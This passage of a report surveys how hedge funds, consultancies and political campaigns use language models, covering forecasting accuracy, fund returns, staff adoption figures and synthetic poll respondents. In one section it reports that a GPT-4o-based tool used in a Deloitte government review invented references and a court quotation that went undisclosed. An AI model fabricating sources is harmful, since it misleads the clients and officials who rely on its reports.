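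The last step is Platt scaling, which corrects this system's forecasts for also being too cautious. The system may give only 60% to an event that should get 85%. Alur and colleagues think this probably comes from the training that makes chatbots agreeable to people. A correction as strong as the one in the earlier example would change a 30% forecast to about 25%.

On ForecastBench, the system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. But that benchmark includes questions of little use to an investor, such as the ratings of chess players, so Alur and colleagues built a harder test from 1,610 heavily traded questions on a prediction market. On that test, the system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone.

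A less accurate forecast can improve a more accurate one if they make different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen. The market had given them 60% and 90%, and the system had given them 80% and 60%. One common measure of accuracy is the average squared distance from the outcome, where lower is better:

- Market: (0.4² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.085
- System: (0.2² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.100
- Average of the two (70% and 75%): (0.3² + 0.25²) / 2 = 0.076

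The system is worse than the market overall, but it was right to be more confident about the first event, which improves the average.

For a fund, this is the most valuable result in the paper because it suggests the system does more than copy the market price. Some of the test questions were about past events, so Alur and colleagues built a process to detect leaked answers. They also ran the system on markets that were still open, and its forecasts were competitive with the market price, though the sample was modest. Better accuracy doesn't guarantee profit, because trading has costs and Bridgewater makes most of its money in currencies, bonds and shares, where competition is tougher than on a prediction market.

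### Whether Bridgewater trades on the forecasts

Bridgewater uses AI to make investment decisions. It states in a risk disclosure that AI tools generate the "investment logic" of its AIA Labs Macro Strategy, and on its *AIA Labs* page that the lab's systems manage billions of dollars. The page also promotes the Forecaster, but no public evidence has come to light that Bridgewater trades on the Forecaster's probabilities.

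A connection is plausible because the same people worked on both. Jasjeet Sekhon, a Yale statistician who co-wrote the Forecaster paper, joined Bridgewater in 2018 as chief scientist for the project that led to the fund, according to Fortune (2024). But the fund relies mainly on machine learning, which can find patterns in decades of prices and economic data without a language model, so Bridgewater could run it profitably without using the Forecaster.

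Of the hedge funds discussed here, the fund is still the clearest example of using these tools to make decisions. Greg Jensen, the executive behind it, described the big jump as using machine intelligence "to generate the alpha", the part of a return that market exposure doesn't explain. People still help with tasks such as managing risk.

Bridgewater's AI fund has had good results, but they don't show that machines invest better than the firm's other teams. The fund had returned 13.2% a year since its launch in late 2023 and managed over $4.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*. In the first nine months of 2026 it gained 16.4%, against 7.25% for the average hedge fund and 18.4% for Pure Alpha, Bridgewater's flagship. In 2025 the AI fund gained 11% and Pure Alpha 34%, according to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E.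 Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026). A fair comparison would also have to account for how much risk each fund took. Pure Alpha had earned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024, so its recent lead may not last.

Bridgewater engineers have presented an in-house research tool called PAT, which combines language models with the firm's written investment knowledge. They say it lets investors finish hours of exploratory research in minutes.

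Staff at Man Group, a large London hedge fund firm, use several language models through a secure in-house service, ManGPT. In a case study for AIMA, the firm said that general-purpose models could already automate parts of its research, and that it was building its own agents to study and predict financial trends. It invested more than $135 million in AI, data and technology in 2025, according to FIA (2026), a trade body for the futures industry, though that sum also covers work unrelated to language models. At a conference in June 2026, Man Group's Antoine Forterre said that agentic AI could "tremendously accelerate the research process". These descriptions of analytical use come from the firm itself, and they don't show how often an agent's finding leads to a trade.

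### Inferring use from trades

Researchers can study what funds buy and sell instead of relying on what they say. Large investment firms in the United States must report their holdings of American shares every quarter on Form 13F. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses these reports to study 644 hedge fund companies from 2016 to the third quarter of 2024.

They first had ChatGPT read transcripts of the calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. It answered 14 questions about each call, such as whether the company expected its revenue to change over the next quarter. Each answer became a score from −1 (a decrease) to 1 (an increase).

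For every fund and quarter, they then tried to explain the fund's purchases and sales in two ways. The first calculation used five ordinary financial variables, including a company's size, its recent share return and changes in analysts' recommendations. The second added the 14 ChatGPT scores. R² is the share of the variation in trades that a calculation explains, and a fund's reliance on generative AI is the difference:

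*Reliance = R² (financial variables and ChatGPT scores) − R² (financial variables only)*

If the financial variables explain 10% of a fund's trades and adding the scores raises this to 35%, the fund's reliance is 0.25. Sheng and colleagues infer ChatGPT use from trades that look as if the manager had read its answers, and do not observe that use directly.

Adding 14 variables raises R² even if they are random numbers, and the fewer shares a fund trades, the larger the effect. For a fund with 60 holdings, 14 random variables would typically add more than 0.2, and the average reliance in the sample is 0.26. To count adopters, Sheng and colleagues therefore use a test that allows for this:

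*F = [(U₁ − U₂) / 14] / [U₂ / (n − 20)]*

Here *U₁* and *U₂* are the amounts of variation that the first and second calculations leave unexplained, and *n* is the number of holdings. A fund counts as an adopter in a quarter if *F* is so large that chance alone would produce it less than 1% of the time.

About 3% of funds passed this test before 2021, when hardly any could have been using such a tool. The share rose to 23% at the end of 2022, or 21% after Sheng and colleagues adjust for false positives. It passed 40% in 2023 and approached 60% in 2024. These figures are close to the share of AIMA's respondents who used generative AI in the front office, about 43% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. The agreement makes both results more credible, since a survey and a statistical analysis of trades are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

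A fifth of funds already appear to be adopters in 2022, which is a little suspicious because ChatGPT only came out on 30 November of that year. Sheng and colleagues point out that programmers could use the underlying model from March 2022. The increase could also have another cause. Interest rates were rising quickly in 2022, so funds may have paid closer attention to what executives said on calls, which would make their trades resemble ChatGPT's scores without any AI. The researchers' survey of hedge fund managers supports their interpretation, because reported adoption followed a similar path and funds that said they used generative AI had higher measured reliance.

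### Whether adopters earn more

Sheng and colleagues then compare returns before and after the technology arrived, in what economists call a difference-in-differences test. In simplified form, they estimate

*Return = β₁ (Reliance × After) + β₂ Reliance + controls*

where *After* is 1 from the third quarter of 2022 and 0 before it. *β₂* measures whether funds with high reliance did better before the technology was available, and *β₁* measures how much that relationship changed afterwards. They find that *β₂* is indistinguishable from zero and *β₁* is positive. After the change, a fund at the 75th percentile of reliance earned 0.45 to 0.87 percentage points more per quarter than one at the 25th, or about 2% to 4% a year, after adjusting for common risks.

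Investment firms that don't run hedge funds saw no significant gains from adoption. Among hedge funds, the gains went to larger, older and more active ones, and were much bigger at those that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT's release. The difference between small and large funds suggests that a $20 subscription isn't enough by itself. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the tool works best alongside good data and skilled people, and that it may widen the gap between investors.

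This is the best available evidence that language models improve returns, but the returns are calculated only from the shares listed on funds' quarterly forms. They leave out bonds, currencies, bets on falling prices, fees and anything a fund bought and sold within a quarter, so an adopter's clients may not have earned 2% to 4% more.

The reliance measure also ignores the direction of trades, so a fund that sold everything ChatGPT was optimistic about would score as highly as one that bought it all. Sheng and colleagues address this by examining individual trades. Those that agreed with ChatGPT's signals returned an average of 2.57% in a quarter, and the ones that disagreed returned 0.35%. The difference is large, but it may show only that the signals were good, because a skilled analyst who reached the same conclusions from the same transcripts would have earned the higher return too.

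Selection is the hardest problem to rule out. Well-run funds may adopt new tools early and also earn more for other reasons, which would also fit the finding that large funds with AI specialists gained the most. The zero for *β₂* doesn't rule this out, because high reliance before 2022 could not have meant using ChatGPT, and so the result doesn't show how the later adopters had been performing. The main calculations control for a fund's size, age, turnover, risk and past return, but not for its number of holdings. Since random variation gives funds with few holdings higher reliance, part of the result could come from concentrated portfolios doing well after 2022.

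ChatGPT outages could help separate the tool's effect from the fund manager's skill, because the two are unrelated. If funds use ChatGPT to trade, their trades should follow its signals less closely during outages, and any advantage should shrink. The test would work best with daily trading records, since most outages last hours and the forms appear once a quarter.

### How long an advantage lasts

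Older forms of AI have a longer record. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), from the American economics institute NBER, summarises a study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu of 7,896 American hedge funds between 2005 and 2024. The study counted a fund as AI-driven only if it described using AI to make predictions and generate trading signals, so a fund whose analysts only consult a chatbot would not count. Most of the AI these funds used was machine learning from before ChatGPT.

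Before 2017, AI-driven funds earned about half a percentage point a month more than other funds. In later years the advantage was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Funds that had adopted AI early also lost their advantage, so the decline did not come from weaker funds adopting AI later and lowering the average.

Chen, Sialm and Xu also control better for selection by comparing AI-driven funds with other funds run by the same firm, which share its management, reputation and much of its technology. The AI-driven funds earned about 0.35 percentage points more a month. This comparison removes many of the differences between firms that could explain Sheng and colleagues' result, though a firm could still assign its best people to the AI fund.

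The two studies are compatible. Sheng and colleagues study a new technology over its first nine quarters, in American shares, while most AI-driven funds in the other study trade on broad economic trends across several markets. Still, the older record suggests that the gain from language models could be temporary. If many funds draw the same conclusion from a transcript, the share price will reflect it sooner and each fund will profit less. Sheng and colleagues found that prices became more efficient as hedge funds used generative AI. A fund with its own data or agents might keep an advantage longer than one that asks a public chatbot the same questions as its rivals.

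In Mercer's survey, 69% of managers said AI had made them more efficient, but only 8% said it had improved returns. Managers have an incentive to claim better returns, so the 8% figure gives little support for a large effect across the industry. But many managers may not know whether AI has improved their returns. In a 2026 survey of 125 European asset managers by EFAMA, their trade association, 64% had AI in live use but only 21.5% measured the return on it (Knab 2026, *EFAMA survey*).

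Measuring that return is difficult. Quantitative managers normally test a strategy on past data, but Morningstar gives two reasons why this works badly with language models. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and it may have learned the outcomes from its training data. A fund can manage the first problem by averaging many runs, as Bridgewater does. Because of the second, a fund can fully trust only results from after the model's training ended, and it replaces its models so often that a long record is hard to build.

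Without good measurements of AI use, people may rely on firms' publicity. Among the 18 large investors AIMA surveyed, 60% said they would be more likely to choose a manager that spends a meaningful part of its budget on generative AI. Nearly all of the more than 300 asset management firms Morningstar has reviewed claim to use AI in some form. Yet Morningstar cites an analysis by the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, which found that only about 145 of 44,000 European investment funds formally disclosed AI use in documents such as prospectuses. Some managers may consider their use too minor to disclose, and others may be exaggerating to clients in ways they would not risk in a legal document.

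Investors seem less influenced by a fund's use of AI than they told AIMA. Chen, Sialm and Xu found no evidence that investors moved extra money into funds because of AI disclosures alone, without good returns.

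## Management consultancies

Management consultancies advise companies and governments on subjects such as strategy, costs and organisation. Unlike hedge funds, they usually get paid even when they are wrong, and clients may never learn whether different advice would have worked better. Consultancies can therefore profit more easily from working faster than from being more accurate. The large firms report using language models heavily, mostly to find information, summarise it and put it on slides, but they say almost nothing about forecasting.

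### How McKinsey's assistant works

McKinsey began giving staff access to Lilli, its in-house assistant, in July 2023 and says every employee had it by October. At launch, Lilli covered more than 40 knowledge sources and 100,000 documents, according to CIO Dive. One mode searched the firm's own archive and the other used external sources.

If a supermarket chain asked McKinsey whether to open small city-centre shops, a consultant could ask Lilli what the firm learned from earlier projects on small shops. Assistants of this kind normally search the archive for relevant passages, then pass the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The consultant could use Lilli's external mode to look up competitors' plans, and then ask for a first draft of the slides.

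Some consultants use language models to test their arguments as well as to write summaries. This is analytical use because the answers could change the advice. Adi Pradhan, an associate partner quoted by McKinsey (2023), used Lilli to "look for weaknesses in our argument and anticipate questions that may arise". In the supermarket example, the model might identify the plan's assumption that city rents will stay flat.

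McKinsey tests new features on small groups of staff before releasing them. It also describes a test in which judges scored work done with and without its Lilli tool for accuracy, richness of content and distinctiveness, without knowing which was which. Blind scoring stops judges from favouring the tool, but McKinsey ran the test itself, and work can score well on all three measures and still recommend the wrong strategy. Such tests also don't show whether a particular answer is correct, so consultants still have to check the source documents.

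### How much the staff use these tools

About a year after McKinsey launched Lilli, 72% of the firm's staff were active on the platform and sent it more than 500,000 prompts a month. The firm had roughly 45,000 employees, so each active user sent about 15 prompts a month on average, less than one per working day. By June 2025, over 75% of the firm's 43,000 employees used Lilli every month, according to Entrepreneur's *McKinsey Is Using AI to Create PowerPoints*. They could also use ChatGPT, but Lilli was the only platform where they could enter confidential client data.

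In January 2026, McKinsey's chief executive, Bob Sternfels, said the firm had 25,000 AI agents alongside 40,000 people. IBTimes UK's *McKinsey CEO Sternfels Warns AI Agents Could Make Thousands of Jobs Disappear* adds that automated search and synthesis had saved 1.5 million hours in a year. That is 37.5 hours per person, or about one working week. The number of agents is a less informative measure of adoption, because a firm can create agents that hardly anyone uses.

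By May 2026, McKinsey was processing about five trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a month, according to IT Masters Mag's *McKinsey controla costos de IA con alertas de consumo*. About 10% of users accounted for 65% of the tokens, so the average user in this group used about 17 times as many as the average user outside it. Consultants and software engineers were among the heaviest users. The firm-wide adoption rate doesn't distinguish people who ask an occasional question from people who work with agents all day.

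Heavy use can also be for trivial tasks. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked audio in which Accenture's agentic AI strategy lead said internal data suggested that non-engineers were driving token consumption. One common task was converting PDFs into slides. Accenture had also reportedly told senior staff to use AI or risk missing promotion, which gives them a reason to use it even where it doesn't help.

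Accenture limited most of its Claude users to $29 a month from 1 October 2026, according to Mint's *Accenture sets ₹2,700 per employee monthly limit on Claude AI usage*. Some employees had been using more than $1,000 worth a month. The new limit would cover three forecasts at the $8 each that Alexander paid FutureSearch. Staff can exceed it if a project or team covers the cost, so expensive analysis will probably be concentrated on work that someone is willing to pay for.

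Evidence for the other firms is thinner. Nearly 90% of employees at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used AI in 2025, according to illuminem, a sustainability news site. BCG (2026) said in April that its employees "now use AI tools daily" and that nearly 4,000 of its 33,500 staff were building AI workflows, but it gave no percentage for daily use. The only figure for Deloitte measures access: Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to make Claude available to 470,000 Deloitte staff. No comparable recent figures were found for Bain or EY.

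Consultants no longer seem to differ clearly from their clients in general AI use. In a survey of 11,749 people for BCG's *AI Is Reshaping Jobs Faster Than Companies Are Reshaping Work* (2026), 74% of white-collar employees without managerial duties used AI regularly. "Regularly" may not mean the same as McKinsey's "monthly", and official surveys find lower rates among workers.

Consultancies have a commercial interest in all these numbers. AI and technology services bring in over 40% of BCG's $14.4 billion revenue. McKinsey's AI division contributes up to 40% of the firm's work, according to Key4biz's *McKinsey 'assume' 25mila agenti AI*. McKinsey also sells clients a version of the architecture behind Lilli, and high use among its own staff helps sell it.

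Reports that clients are struggling with AI can also help consultancies win business. BCG's survey found that a clear strategy raised AI's impact by 25 percentage points, while better tools raised it by only five. This may be true, but BCG sells strategy advice and stands to benefit from the finding.

### Research, drafting and forecasting

BCG's best-known tools are for office work. According to MY-CPE, a training company for accountants, they include Deckster, which builds slides from 800 to 900 approved templates, and Ava, which answers staff questions about IT and human resources. Consultants working on client projects build about 80% of BCG's custom GPTs (chatbots set up for a particular task), including tools for pricing analysis and for finding faults in supply chains. BCG's research team reviews the ones that work before sharing them across the firm. These consultant-built tools are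 better evidence of analytical use than any of the adoption rates.

Public descriptions of Lilli and BCG's tools don't mention estimating probabilities of future events or using synthetic respondents in place of a client's customers. Consultancies keep client work confidential, so some may do both. BCG says in *Unlocked Potential, Transformative Impact* (2026) that it uses scenario planning to manage its own strategic risks, including the spread of generative AI. But consultants wrote scenarios by hand long before language models, so this isn't evidence that BCG uses a language-model tool for scenario planning.

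Consultancies may also have less reason than funds to want numerical forecasts, because these are much easier to score than a slide that describes three possible futures. If a firm tells fifty clients that something has a 70% chance of happening, somebody can later count how often it happened.

In December 2026, McKinsey sent 35,000 employees personal reports on their AI use that year, according to *麦肯锡为员工推出“2026年度AI报告”，为3.5万名员工总结AI使用情况* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家 relaying Business Insider. The reports sort employees into four skill levels and list their most used tools and most common tasks. McKinsey therefore seems to have the data to estimate how much of its AI use is drafting and how much is analysis.

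### Evidence on speed and quality

The best-known experiment on consultants, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It gave 758 BCG consultants 18 tasks about developing and marketing a new shoe, and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

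The researchers also chose a business problem that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes that changed what the figures meant. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. Current models are far better than GPT-4 was in 2023, so this result is weak evidence of which tasks a model would fail today, but people may still accept a convincing wrong answer. BCG employees co-wrote the study, so it was not fully independent, though a firm selling AI services had little to gain from reporting that consultants did worse with AI.

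No experiment of similar size appears to have tested consultants with current agentic tools. More recent evidence comes mostly from professionals' self-reports. In December 2025, BCG surveyed 300 finance, law and tax professionals who use AI, but no management consultants. A year earlier, tools made for these professions had led general chatbots by 24 percentage points on a measure of how much human rework their output needed, but by 2025 general chatbots led by nine points.

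If the same is true in consulting, a firm's advantage probably comes more from the documents it can search than from its software. Reported time savings rose only modestly over the same year, and 14% of respondents used AI for more than a fifth of their tasks. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey of professionals, only 18% said their organisation collects data on its return from AI.

### The Deloitte refund

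In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the IT system it uses to automate penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that a Deloitte report cited a nonexistent book attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

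The department published a corrected version online in October. Deloitte had removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewritten the reference list, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). Deloitte also disclosed in the new version that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which it had not mentioned in the July version. It refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract, according to CFO Dive.

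Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings, and the department agreed that the report's substance had not changed. They may be right, since a review of an IT system can rest mainly on the system's records. But quoting a court accurately matters in a report about penalties, and readers could not tell which other passages the model had written.

Rudge caught the error because anyone can check whether a book exists. A poor comparison or a badly judged probability can't be checked that way, so there are probably more failures in AI-assisted analysis than the scandals have revealed. A newer model might invent fewer references, but Deloitte still needed to check every one, and evidently it did not.

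The affair did not slow Deloitte's adoption of AI. Anthropic announced its agreement with the firm within days of the corrected report. Clients' instructions on AI also remain patchy in related professions. About two-thirds of the corporate respondents to the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey thought their outside firms should use AI, but fewer than 20% required it in guidelines or tender documents. About 40% of professionals had some clients who told them to use AI and others who told them not to.

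### Analysis that governments get second-hand

Consultancies sell to both optimising actors and deliberating bodies, which makes the two harder to compare. BCG has clients in the private, public and social sectors. Accenture and Anthropic planned products for the public sector, banks and drug companies. A ministry can therefore receive analysis that a consultant produced with a chatbot, even if its own staff never use one.

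The Australian case shows how hard adoption is to measure. The corrected report, quoted in Business Insider's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*, says the AI tool was "licensed by DEWR and hosted on DEWR's Azure tenancy". DEWR is the department, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud service. A survey of software licences would have counted the department as a user, although it was Deloitte that used the tool for the review. The department evidently already had access to a language model and was paying for people to do the work.

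Access through a consultancy is slower than having the skill in-house. The report came out about seven months after the contract was signed. A ministry that gets only a finished report also can't easily change an assumption and rerun the analysis.

A consultancy that advises a ministry may also advise companies the ministry regulates, and those companies can pass its analysis to their lobbying departments. BCG has a process for managing conflicts between clients, but even a strict process would not stop the ministry and the companies from buying similar research.

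Adoption through consultancies also favours the executive over the legislature. The department chose the questions for Deloitte and received its answers, while members of parliament could read the report only once the department published it. The first version gave no indication that Deloitte had used a language model to help write it.

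## Election campaigns and political consultants

Political consultants also sell advice, but their clients find out on election day whether they won. The consultants make advertisements, run polls, raise money and help decide which voters a campaign should contact. Most American political consultants now use language models every week, mainly for office work and research. Some campaigns also question synthetic respondents, whose answers can be close to real poll results on familiar questions but far off on new ones.

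### What consultants use AI for

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade body, has surveyed its members about AI twice. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025) covers 200 people who responded that spring. The 2026 report of the same name covers 213 who responded in March, with a margin of error of 6.7 percentage points.

| Share of consultants | Spring 2025 | March 2026 |
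|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least weekly | 59% | 83% |
| Use AI daily | 34% | 57% |
| Use AI daily (Republicans) | 44% | 64% |
| Use AI daily (Democrats) | 28% | 49% |
| Use a custom AI built for campaigns | 12% | 9% |

The real increase may be somewhat smaller, because the 2025 sample included 61 lapsed members, who may do less political work. If they were half as likely as the others to use AI daily, the rate among current members was about 40% in spring 2025, still 17 points lower than in 2026. Consultants also use AI much more than American workers overall, about 43% of whom used generative AI for their jobs at all in early 2026.

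When asked in 2026 how AI had helped them most, 38% of consultants chose drafting proposals, presentations and internal documents, 37% chose summarising or analysing research, news and transcripts, 34% chose brainstorming about messages and strategy, and 28% chose automating routine work such as meeting notes. Summarising and analysing grew fastest, from 24% the year before. It is also the closest of the four to analytical use, since a consultant may base an attack on what a model finds in an opponent's speeches.

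Brainstorming with language models can also affect strategy, though people still choose among the ideas. One consultant told AAPC that ChatGPT was a genius at producing bad ideas, 30 of them in five minutes, which helped the consultant find a good one.

Use of purpose-built tools hasn't grown in the same way. Use of custom campaign AI fell from 12% to 9%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The wording of the question also matters, because 31% of the same respondents said they used "custom-built AI tools or automated workflows tailored to my work". That description probably covers simpler tools, such as a saved set of instructions for writing fundraising emails. Only 13% actively used agentic tools, and another 26% had experimented with them.

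Large firms buy more advanced products. Among consultants at firms with 26 or more staff, 61% said their firm paid for enterprise or custom tools, compared with 14% at firms with up to five. The gap is much smaller for agentic tools, which 49% at the large firms and 33% at the small ones had tried. This is a fairer comparison, because a three-person firm has little need for a company-wide contract.

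A smaller survey also suggests that most of this work happens out of voters' sight. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports that about two-thirds of 68 campaign professionals used AI for research and news monitoring, but only 23% for voter targeting. A third had no AI policy. The survey's organisers write political newsletters and work as consultants, and their readers are probably more interested in technology than most campaign staff.

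### The gap between the parties

With about 96 respondents from each party, the 15-point gap in daily use in 2026 could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points. But the 2025 survey found almost the same gap, 16 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2026, 14% of Republican consultants (roughly 13 people) used a custom campaign AI, compared with 3% of Democrats (roughly three people).

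Consultants' attitudes toward AI differ even more by party. AAPC found that 59% of Republican consultants expect AI to have a positive effect on campaigns, compared with 27% of Democrats. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* attributes the Democrats' caution to worries about privacy and jobs.

The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official told Axios that Gemini works well with the committee's existing tools and that staff had used AI more under the new policy.

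The rule also covers only the committee's own staff, so it doesn't show which tools are used by most of the people who do this work for the party's candidates. In the AAPC survey, 77% of Democratic consultants used ChatGPT and 45% used Claude.

Several Democratic campaigns and groups have used AI to learn about voters. Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to Daisychain, whose software holds text conversations with voters, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*. Volunteers for Swing Left, a progressive group, record voice memos after speaking with voters at their doors. AI software analyses hundreds of these memos to help campaigns adjust their messages.

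Vector Political, a Democratic firm, says it sent more than 3 million texts through AI agents and had over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The agents record what voters care about, so a campaign can use the conversations as research. However, there was about one conversation for every 86 texts, and people who chat with a campaign by text are unlikely to be typical voters.

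Democrats also have more money behind their campaign technology. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* reports that Higher Ground Labs, a progressive investment fund, has invested $50 million since 2017, though not only in AI. Startup Caucus, a Republican counterpart, had announced only one investment since 2022, of $50,000. The Republican lead in everyday use and enthusiasm may therefore not extend to the tools each side is building.

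### How synthetic respondents work

A candidate for governor might want to know whether voters would support a toll road. A normal poll would take days, because interviewers have to find people willing to answer. With synthetic respondents, the campaign starts by creating perhaps 1,000 profiles of imaginary voters, such as a 58-year-old nurse who lives in a small town, owns her home and voted Republican in 2024.

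Software then gives a language model one profile at a time, tells it to answer as that person would, and asks about the toll road. The model either picks one answer or gives a probability for each, such as 65% for support, 30% for opposition and 5% for "don't know".

The last step is weighting, as in an ordinary poll. If half the profiles are under 45 but people under 45 will cast only 40% of the votes, each younger profile must count for less. If 60% of the younger profiles and 40% of the older ones support the road, the unweighted result is 50%, and the weighted result is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40%, or 48%.

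Most of the difficulty in simulating survey respondents is in building their profiles. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, gave each synthetic respondent the traits of a real member of its survey panel (*Methodology*, 2026). The profile included the person's age, income, religious attendance and past votes, plus 71 items from an earlier survey. GPT-5.1, acting as a social scientist, then added observations about what the profile implied. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the survey one question at a time with access to its earlier answers, which helped keep its responses consistent.

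A campaign doesn't usually have such a panel. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, started from anonymous census records instead. These contain no political opinions, so the researchers estimated each person's party, ideology and 2024 vote from about 15,000 real interviews. They put the cost of such interviews at $65,000 to $70,000. A good synthetic poll still relies on many real interviews, though running it may take minutes.

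### How close the answers come to real polls

Pew repeated three of its 2026 surveys with synthetic respondents. The results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points, according to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). The average error was 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats. Some of the larger misses, including several from Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), would have mattered to a campaign:

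| Opinion | Group | Real people | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of President Trump, April | All adults | 34% | 46% |
| Approve of President Trump, April | Republicans | 69% | 88% |
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | Republicans | 67% | 93% |
| Think the war will leave Iranians worse off | Democrats | 56% | 94% |
| Likely to follow the World Cup | Hispanic adults | 42% | 97% |

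The synthetic respondents had also put Trump's approval at 46% in January, when the real figure was 37%, and they then missed a further fall of three points. Campaigns repeat polls largely to catch such changes. The model was trained on text written before much of what made Trump unpopular had happened.

Pew Research Center could have used a method more favourable to the technology. It ran the model at a low reasoning setting and added up the answers of simulated individuals, which it notes is generally less accurate than asking a model directly for the overall percentages. Newer models have also come out since.

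Morris and colleagues tried to make the method work as well as possible. Their system was off by 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections and by 2.1 points on Trump's approval, close to the differences expected between two real polls of 1,000 people. But its error averaged 6.6 points over 16 questions and reached 12.8 points on a question about awareness of recent events in Venezuela.

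The system did well on questions where party loyalty almost determines the answer. Pollsters have also published thousands of results on Trump's approval, so the model had plenty to learn from. A campaign can read those polls for free and is more likely to need help with questions nobody has asked yet.

Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. A larger sample of real people reduces random error, but synthetic respondents all come from one model and share its mistakes. Morris and colleagues also found that newer models and live news didn't reliably improve the answers. They did this work for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, so they have an interest in the result, though they describe their method in detail.

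Pew's synthetic Democrats and Republicans were often much more united than real ones, while Morris and colleagues' system put each party too close to an even split. This may be because Pew's model had to give a single answer for each person, which often produces the stereotypical one. Morris and colleagues asked for probabilities, which let the model spread its estimate across several answers. Because the errors can go in either direction, a campaign can't apply a standard correction to its own tool without testing it on real people.

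### Tests on elections

In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election that *General Decision Models* (2026) uses for comparison, synthetic voters picked the right winner in 46 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.), one more than a forecast that repeated the 2020 winners would have. The average error was about three points.

Studies outside the United States have had mixed results. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, and its better results were about as accurate as late pre-election polls. However, the models came out years after the vote, so their training data may have included the result.

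*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) correctly predicted the winner in all three South Korean presidential elections it tested, but in neither of the two general elections. Yet its average error was larger for the presidential elections, at 7.5 points compared with 4.9 for the general elections. A simulation can have a large error and still predict the winner of a lopsided race, so counting correct winners is a poor way to judge these tools.

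Predictions made before a vote are harder to find. Foundry DST, a tool from the consulting firm Saxum, simulates how Oklahomans would react to products, laws and candidates. According to KGOU's *An Oklahoma consulting firm is selling an AI tool* (2026), the tool put the candidate who went on to lead June's Republican primary for governor in third place. Saxum adjusted the tool, which then predicted that Mike Mazzei would get 50.7% of the vote in the August runoff. He won with 50.28%.

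The tool's error of 0.42 points was larger than the 0.28-point error of a 50–50 guess. On 9 October it had the Democrat, Cyndi Munson, leading Mazzei by 9.2 points in one congressional district, with 81% confidence. Three days later it had Mazzei ahead by about two points. Public opinion rarely moves by 11 points in three days, so much of that change probably came from the tool.

### Which campaigns use them

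Aaru, an American start-up, is the best-known seller of simulated voters. Albergotti (2024), in *No people, no problem*, reported that Aaru's surveys usually had about 5,000 AI respondents, took no more than 90 seconds and cost less than a tenth as much as a human poll. Its founders said that political campaigns and super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) had hired the company, and that one campaign in California relied mainly on Aaru for its polling. They also said they had predicted a New York primary to within 371 votes, though they could have chosen to mention only their most accurate predictions.

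By spring 2026, Republican strategists were using Aaru to test advertisements and ask simulated voters about candidates, according to Axios. They also used MiroFish, which uses polls and news stories to predict how events such as an end to the Iran war would affect voters. Most of the sources were anonymous.

Brazilian campaigns bought similar services for the 2026 elections. Brasil 247's *Campanhas adotam "eleitores sintéticos" para orientar estratégias políticas*, citing the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, gives an average price of about R$65,000 a month for services such as SVA Solutions–Galaxies. A traditional study of about a thousand people costs around R$150,000. The subscription therefore saves money only for campaigns that need studies often, and a campaign that needed just one every three months would pay more for the subscription.

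No named campaign in either country is known to have credited a particular decision to synthetic respondents. There is evidence that some campaigns have used purpose-built tools, but not yet that they have based decisions on the results.

Tools with errors of 12 points could still be useful to a campaign. If a tool overstates support for two slogans by ten points each, it can still identify the better one. None of the studies above tests whether synthetic respondents rank messages correctly, though campaigns could benefit more from accurate rankings than from another estimate of Trump's approval.

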